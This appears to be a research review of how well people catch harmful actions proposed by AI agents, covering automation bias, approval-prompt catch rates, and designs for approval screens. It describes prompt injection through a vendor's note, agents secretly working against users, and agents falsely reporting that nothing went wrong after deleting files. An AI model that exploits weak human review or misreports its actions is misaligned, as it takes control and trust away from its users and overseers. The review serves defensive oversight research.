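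The readers coped better with false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they seldom accepted a wrong warning of cancer, even though they spent less time looking at those images too. A flag gives the reader a particular spot to examine, but without one the reader has to search the whole image. This is a reason to worry about agent commands that a harness treats as routine, because a user who has learned to look for warnings may check an unmarked command less carefully than if the harness marked nothing.

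The term "automation bias" may also overstate the machine's role. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. People who are unsure tend to rely on whatever advice they have. A user may therefore defer to an agent much as they would to a competent colleague, and reminding them that it is only a machine might change little.

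### Doctors who kept their own judgement

Expertise sometimes protects people almost completely from accepting wrong proposals. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The advanced trainees also gave the right estimates a median trust rating of 5 out of 5, and the wrong ones a median of 1.

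These trainees had far less experience than the veterans who misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Their task was easier to check, which probably explains why they did better. They read a description of the findings instead of interpreting an image, and the wrong estimates were usually off by 40 percentage points or more. Someone who understood the findings could see at once that the number didn't fit. The early-stage trainees often lacked that knowledge, so some of their errors were probably due to ignorance rather than misplaced trust.

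A much larger trial in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot took the patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and the consultations that followed were 28.7% shorter.

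If the specialists had been adopting the chatbot's conclusions, their notes on patients who had used it should have differed from notes on patients who had not. Tao and colleagues tried to classify the notes by group and did barely better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, tests and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

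It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would probably miss an occasional wrong diagnosis that a specialist accepted, because a few such cases would make little difference among more than a thousand notes. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how often the specialists caught one. The specialists also met every patient straight after reading the report and could ask their own questions. Someone approving an agent's command usually has no second source of information.

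The acceptance rate for errors in real patient care falls somewhere in between. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drug treatment. They caught a much larger share of errors than the radiologists with the pretend AI did, but a quarter is still a lot when an accepted error can put a patient on blood thinners.

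Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why, but physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. If so, telling people to trust machines less would not be enough, because they also need a way to distinguish good output from bad.

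### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy is to make people think about the problem before they can rely on the machine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this online with 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

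Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think. In one, they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The results for finding the right ingredient were as follows:

| Condition | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
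|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The middle column shows what people could have seen for themselves. On meals the AI got wrong, people answered correctly about half the time without its help but only 8% of the time with it. Since about half of the answers would have been wrong anyway, a little under half of the errors people made with the AI were avoidable. The forcing designs recovered part of the loss, but people still did much worse than they would have alone.

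Forcing people to think did not make them more accurate overall. They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67%. In approval-prompt terms, the catch rate rose, and the false refusal rate probably did too. That is worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless refusal.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. The wait gave people time to form a view of the meal, which may be why it helped. A delay before approving an agent's command would not have the same effect if the command is already on the screen, because the user doesn't need to work out their own answer.

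When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A product team that chooses an approval prompt by user preference could therefore end up with one of the less safe designs. Forcing helped participants who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others at the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute.

Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for training doctors, who would state their own reasoning to a supervisor before looking at the AI's. This also keeps the doctors' reasoning skills in practice, but Liu and colleagues give no trial results for the approach.

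### When explanations help

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where participants worked on three sets of problems with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their results further.

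Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that such explanations had been too much work to check. If following an explanation takes about as long as solving the problem, people may as well solve it themselves or just accept the answer. The researchers built a maze task in which they could vary how hard it was to solve the problem and to check the explanation. Participants had to say which of four possible exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

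In some conditions, the AI's route was drawn on the maze. For small and medium mazes, this made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. For large mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, people who saw the drawn route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right, up") did not help, presumably because people had to trace them through the maze step by step.

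The researchers then made the machine's errors as obvious as they could. A wrong route always passed through a wall, and in this version everything beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, but the result suggests that people do not defer to a machine once they can plainly see that it is wrong.

In another experiment with large mazes, each participant earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

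That trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Checking a proposal is worth the effort if

chance the proposal is wrong × chance a check would reveal it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and each missed error adds two hours of work. Checking a proposal then saves the user an average of 36 seconds of work. If the check takes a minute, a sensible user will skip it. If a better display cuts the check to 10 seconds and reveals 90% of the errors, checking saves about 65 seconds of work and is worth doing.

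An explanation can also discourage checking. If it sounds so convincing that the user believes only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, even the improved check seems worth just 6.5 seconds, and they will skip it again. This may have happened with the explanations that Bansal's team tested, which raised acceptance without making errors easier to find.

Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer in their maze experiments came with a visibly broken route, but an agent's mistakes may not be so visible. A language model that has misunderstood a task can write a fluent, consistent justification for the wrong command. If a malicious web page has misled the agent, the agent's explanation will probably contain the same false premise. A list of the files that a command would delete is more like the route drawn on the maze, provided that the harness works it out from the command itself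 and not from the agent's description.

Less evidence supports showing people how confident the machine is. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggests it as a safeguard for radiology, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But Buçinca's team found no significant difference between a version that displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure and one that gave only an explanation. A confidence figure shows people when to be careful but doesn't make checking any easier.

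### Seeing the machine fail

Another idea is to let people experience a system's mistakes before they rely on it. The radiologists instead started with ten suggestions that were all correct. A user who first tries an agent on a few simple tasks and sees it succeed has a similar start.

The experiments above give only indirect evidence for this remedy. In the maze studies, everyone first practised with an AI that made mistakes, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Many still accepted wrong exits later when checking was laborious, so having seen failures was not enough. But because every participant had this practice, the studies can't show whether it reduced the problem. The physicians in Pakistan had learned about the failings of language models in a course, which is different from being misled by one.

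Failures would probably teach people most if they showed them where to look for errors. If an agent gets a date wrong in a practice session, its user may check dates more carefully but still be unprepared for a command that deletes the wrong folder. Repeated obvious failures could also raise the false refusal rate by making users wary of good proposals.

### How approving an action differs from taking advice

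Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who had to produce an answer. A radiologist has to choose a category whether or not the software suggests one, and choosing a different category takes no more clicks than agreeing. With an approval prompt, "yes" lets the task continue, while "no" leaves the user to work out what should happen instead. The harness runs nothing until the user answers, but everyone expects the task to proceed.

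Approvers have also seldom formed their own view. The specialists in China could question a patient, and the radiologists had an image that existed before the AI commented on it. A developer often learns what the next step might be from the approval prompt, and may have delegated the task because they didn't know how to do it. They have nothing to compare the proposal with unless they stop and work out the step themselves. This probably makes wrong proposals easier to accept than wrong advice, although the medical studies don't show by how much.

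Reviewing an agent's action is in one respect easier than correcting a diagnosis, because a reviewer who suspects something is wrong can refuse without finding the right answer. In Buçinca's study, people using the forcing designs departed from wrong suggestions 52% of the time but found the right ingredient only 27% of the time. In the other departures, they replaced one mistake with another. If the suggestions had been an agent's commands, every departure would have stopped a wrong command.

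Making people commit first would have to be adapted for agents, because asking a developer to write each command before seeing the agent's version would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Before the task starts, the developer could instead specify a few things they want, such as which folders the agent may change and who may receive the results. They could then check each proposal against those decisions, however the prompt is laid out. This is quicker than reconstructing the whole plan and gives them a basis for judgment that didn't come from the agent. It would not catch a harmful action inside the permitted folders, and a user who doesn't know which folders the task involves would have to guess or ask the agent.

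## How often do people catch a harmful action proposed by an AI agent?

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But when the agent describes how it intends to do a whole task and asks whether to go ahead, users reject the plan 39% of the time.

Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex. But a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a wrong feature or a missing step, and rejecting a plan wastes little effort because the work hasn't started. The 39% does at least show that users of this agent are willing to say no to it.

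### How people avoid the prompts

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow practically anything. For example, a rule that permits every Python command also permits a Python program that deletes the user's files. Anthropic puts the share of users with such broad rules at 43%, and the share with rules that allow any shell command outright at 5%, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Depending on which is correct, nearly half or about a quarter of active users had in effect switched off approval for shell commands.

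A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no approval prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. These figures date from before 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default.

People sometimes set standing approval rules without careful thought. Before an experiment on permission systems in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

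Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

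Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. However, developers who inspected an agent's line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of sensitive files without close review.

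Some of these people may be supervising their agents in another way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches an agent and stops it when it goes wrong may have more control than someone who clicks through every prompt. However, an interruption usually comes after the agent has started, which is soon enough to correct a clumsy bug fix but may be too late to stop it deleting a database.

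### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 2 are harmful, and its user refuses 3% of the 998 harmless ones, or about 30.

- If the user catches both harmful proposals, they refuse 32 in total and approve 96.8%.
- If the user misses both, they refuse 30 in total and approve 97.0%.

Both approval rates round to 97%, although the catch rate is 100% in one case and zero in the other. When harmful proposals are this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how often the user approves harmless ones.

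An approval rate is more informative about how many harmful actions people catch when harmful proposals are common. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were harmful and the user approved 97% of the 1,000, they refused 30, so they caught at most 30 of the 100 harmful ones. Anthropic does not report how many of the prompts behind its 97% approval rate were harmful.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic put the rate at 93%. Since then, users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they want.

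To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which proposals are harmful. The simplest way is to plant some.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested this on 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

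143 testers refused the harmful command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's AI reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
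|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation and approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position, or how many testers saw it late. Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it explains only part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command when it came early.

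Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they did so about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, then a catch rate of 17% shows some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, while a catch rate of 5% shows hardly any.

If the user in the example above caught harmful proposals at the testers' overall rate, and the two decisions were independent, they would approve at least one of the two harmful proposals 98% of the time. The user's approval rate would still be 97%.

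There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to real work. The testers were using borrowed code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the folder. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

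Because each person had only one trial, the cause of the low rate is also unclear. One tester in seven may be careful enough to catch nearly everything, or every tester may catch one dangerous command in seven. An organisation could solve the first problem by choosing its reviewers well, but for the second it would have to change the prompts or add other checks.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and auto mode is built to block destructive commands like these. The article describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, manual approval would be a reliable safeguard only if the true catch rate were several times higher than the measured one.

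### When an attacker has turned the agent against its user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice their own agent deceiving them. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, where 303 participants each did three of nine tasks with an agent's help. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and answering email. In every task, the agent worked against the user, for example by favouring the wrong candidate or leaking private information. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

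Participants received one of three kinds of warning about the risks of using an agent. Of those who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside each of the agent's answers and 25% of those whose work stopped for an alert when the agent produced something suspicious. Across all three groups, 14.1% noticed something. Only 2.7% could correctly describe what had happened.

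Li and colleagues generously counted people who answered "unsure" as having noticed. Every task contained a deception, so the experiment can't show how many people would have had the same doubts about an honest agent. Participants also didn't have to approve each action. An approval prompt would at least have given them a moment to stop and think, so the experiment is better evidence of what people notice while working than of what they would refuse if asked.

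Some of Li and colleagues' numbers conflict. They describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. In another table, 85 people noticed an attack, which is 28% of the participants rather than 14.1%. Both figures could be right if 14.1% is a share of tasks, not people. Either way, a large majority did not notice an attack.

The interrupting alert worked best when the agent's output was easy to check. Detection rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. For travel bookings, where people had to compare itineraries in detail, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This fits the maze experiments, where easier checking also helped.

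Participants who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the deception often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. One said that the alert improved their "overall sense of safety".

Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are especially vulnerable, because 6.8% of them noticed something with the disclaimer, compared with 9.6% of other participants. But there were so few detections in either group that this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in the medical task, even though they rated it the most serious of the nine.

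### Defects in code that seems to work

Expertise did help in an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, passing the tests but breaking one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

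Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

When people missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and their average confidence was almost as high as when they fixed the defect. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although part of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

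Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are very small, and overall people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, a single success was enough to undo the effect, which is a problem for anyone supervising an agent that usually succeeds.

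Giving people feedback on their own performance might help more. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They had also had more practice by then, so the feedback may not explain the whole increase.

Unlike someone answering an approval prompt, these participants had to fix the mistake as well as notice it. But they had several minutes, a written list of requirements and the chance to run the code.

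In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that human supervision did help agents avoid more of the website designs meant to manipulate visitors, such as boxes ticked in advance. The agents often fell for these designs, so supervisors had many mistakes to catch. Supervisors could step in at any time, but their attention narrowed and their mental workload grew.

### Damage in real use

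Public reports of real damage suggest that often nobody reviewed the action. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files or having flaws that would allow it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action. The two groups overlap slightly.

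These reports can't show how often people catch harmful actions, because people rarely complain publicly about a command they refused. Most of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The user was also seldom the only cause. Zhong and colleagues traced 218 reports partly to the harness and 168 partly to the model.

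Among the reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83%. That figure is probably too high, because someone who never discovers a leaked password can't report it. Even users who noticed promptly were often too late to undo the harm. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what they had lost.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded whether the user had explicitly asked for the action and how serious any harm was, with "serious" meaning at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

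So harmful actions do get past manual approval in real work. The comparison with auto mode is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode and may have used each one for different tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users refused in these sessions, so neither percentage is a miss rate.

### Comparing the catch rates

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) and the study by Hossain and colleagues are experiments on the design of permission systems that also measured how people respond to ordinary approval prompts. From these experiments, the table includes only participants who used a conventional prompt for every action.

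| Study | What people reviewed | Share that was harmful | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One prompt per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code from an agent | 33% (silent defects) | 39% | Not reported |
| Yan | Everyday actions, such as purchases and messages | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Office actions, such as sending files | 50% | 45% | 8% |
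| Li and colleagues | An agent's help with work tasks | 100% | 9% noticed, with a disclaimer only | Not measurable |

Rarity doesn't appear to be the main reason people miss harmful actions. Harmful actions become more common down the table, and catch rates are higher in the middle rows than in the first, but Li's participants met a deception in every task and had the lowest catch rate.

A comparison within a single task gives cleaner evidence about how rarity affects detection. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, a pattern known from visual search as the low-prevalence effect. In one version of the task, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one. Combining several people's answers reduced most errors, but not these misses. Experiments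 in which a third or half of the proposals are harmful therefore probably overstate the share of harmful actions people would catch in normal use, where such actions are rare.

The choice of task matters at least as much. In Yan's experiment, 12% of people refused to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Both actions count as overreach because they went beyond what the user's task authorised, but many people might welcome the phone call. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of Dissanayake's silent defects, depending on the task. Any of these studies could have produced a very different catch rate with a different selection of harmful actions.

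These experiments also differ from real use because none of them put participants' own files or money at risk. Real users have more reason to check, but also more pressure to finish.

The studies also differed in how far they primed people to look for problems. Hossain's participants, whose only job was to approve or deny requests, caught 45% of the harmful actions. Yan's participants, who had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, caught 60%. Anthropic's testers and Li's participants were busy with other work, and caught or noticed 14% and 9%, respectively. Dissanayake's participants, who were responsible for handing over correct code, fell in between. The students in the app store experiment, who had been quizzed on what to refuse, also did well at first.

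This pattern fits the results better than rarity does, though five studies that differ in so many ways can't establish it. Even people responsible for checking can miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

A developer who approves commands in the middle of other work most resembles Anthropic's testers, and so probably catches closer to one in seven dangerous commands than one in two. Someone who sets out to check a change to a live database may do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but it didn't test how many dangerous commands they catch in such reviews.

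## What should an approval prompt show?

Most approval prompts contain little that would help a reviewer decide. Wang and colleagues examined 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, 15 of which prompted people to approve actions during a task. A few prompts gave no details about the action. The typical prompt showed a command on a single line. Some systems showed more for file edits and whole plans, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, but not for the individual commands that make up most requests.

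Displaying the command in full would help with some requests, but not with the one in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues.

### A harmless request with a harmful history

In that example, the user allows only summary totals to go to the auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note have led the agent to fill report.csv with raw invoice rows instead. The agent now asks to send that file to the auditor.

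In a second hypothetical run, the agent ignores the planted instructions and fills report.csv with totals. Its final request is identical, with the same tool, file name and recipient. A reviewer who sees only the request can't tell the two runs apart. Over many such pairs, their catch rate would on average equal their false refusal rate, however carefully they read.

The reviewer could open the file, and in this case the raw rows would reveal the problem. But a file's contents don't always show where they came from. A list of prices looks the same whether the agent copied it from a public catalogue or a confidential contract.

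Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier steps. They contrast it with a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, where the evidence is in the request itself and highlighting the recipient is enough.

### Four principles

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for cumulative violations, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

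1. **Restate the user's restriction.** The screen quotes "summary totals only" as the user wrote it, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record and not from the agent's description.
3. **State the combined consequence.** Just above the decision buttons, the screen says, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the agent would be sending this file to the auditor.
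4. **Link each claim to its evidence.** The screen highlights the recorded steps that support the statement, and the reviewer can open them. If evidence is missing, the screen shows the gap.

The reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction, because the screen does not label the action a violation. Users of the wallet decoder could follow a red label instead.

### Where the facts come from

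An agent is a poor source for these facts. If the vendor's note has misled it, it may describe report.csv as the summary the user wanted. Agents also give false accounts even when nobody has attacked them. In one incident collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

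The Cumulative Consent Ledger therefore uses a separate recorder to log the agent's actual tool calls, with their inputs and effects. The design assumes that an attacker who can steer the agent cannot alter this log.

A second program uses the log to work out where each file came from. If the agent creates a file from inputs 1 to k, the program applies this rule:

origins of the new file ⊇ origins of input 1 ∪ … ∪ origins of input k

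A new file inherits the origins of all its inputs. If the agent copies raw rows into draft.csv and then copies draft.csv into report.csv, the program still links report.csv to the raw rows. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read an input without using any of it.

In the invoice case, the log has to record what the agent did with the raw rows, such as adding them up or copying them. Knowing where the data came from is not enough, because genuine totals also come from raw rows. If the log is too incomplete to tell what the agent did, the program returns "unknown" and does not treat the action as safe.

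Hossain and colleagues tested this software on 120 harmful requests, scripted as variations on 24 scenarios. It recognised 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It recognised 86% of the cumulative violations with the full log, but only 64% with part of it missing. A reviewer who relies on the screen is therefore likely to miss some violations because the software has not found the connection.

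### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues also tested the screen on people. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers from social media to four screens, 20 to each. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful proposals, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
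| The description and the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| All of this, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

From the first screen to the last, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% and the false refusal rate from 8% to 14%. The gap widened from 37 to 62 percentage points, so people got better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones and weren't just refusing more.

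Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Showing the exact inputs cut approvals of harmful proposals by 12 percentage points and added only seven seconds to review time.

Organising the facts probably helps, but the benefit is less certain. People approved 39 of 120 harmful proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised screen. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised screen lowered approvals of harmful proposals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The organised screen also seemed to save about five seconds per decision.

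The organised screen showed no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

The experiment probably overstates how much the third screen would help real users. The first two screens left out the user's restriction. Real users would have set that restriction themselves, so some of the gain may come from information they would already have, at least until they forgot it.

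Some of the cumulative violations were also probably easier to spot than the one in the invoice example. People who saw only a short description refused 54 of 120 harmful proposals. If they judged the same mix as the people with the later screens, only 40 of those 120 were local violations, so they refused at least 14 cumulative ones without seeing any earlier steps. This suggests that some of these requests looked suspicious on their own.

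Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. A confident but wrong statement could create the automation bias that the screen is meant to counter, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether reviewers notice such errors.

### The cost of a longer prompt

At the median times in the experiment, someone who answers five prompts a day would spend less than three minutes on the organised screen. With 60 prompts, they would spend 33 minutes, compared with 16 on the short description.

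In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to give approval in advance.

Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how many proposals are harmful. Suppose 1% are, and the screens work as well as they did in the experiment. For every 100 proposals, the organised screen takes 28 minutes longer than the short description and stops about 0.3 more harmful actions. Stopping one more harmful action therefore means about an hour and a half more reading and 19 more false refusals. If only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the extra reading alone rises to about 15 hours for each one stopped.

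That could be reasonable for protecting a company's customer records, but not for avoiding a failed test run. The estimate also holds only if people keep reading. Participants rated the workload at 43 out of 100 with the organised screen and 27 with the short description, and their sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. Someone who saw the organised screen 60 times a day would probably start to skim it, especially if nearly every request was harmless. It therefore makes most sense for a few serious actions a day.

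### Faster checking, more misplaced confidence

A better display can speed up checking without helping people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second and third studies, participants judged finished answers instead of approving actions in advance, but they still had to find the important details in a long record, as a reviewer with a log does.

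The first study used Magentic-UI's standard display, which lists each step and adds summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and a participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

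The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments also suggest a problem with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

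In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log, linked the two, and compared this display with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size.

The detailed figures imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy differed only on the correct answers, where people wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The new display appeared to save time. When people recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one.

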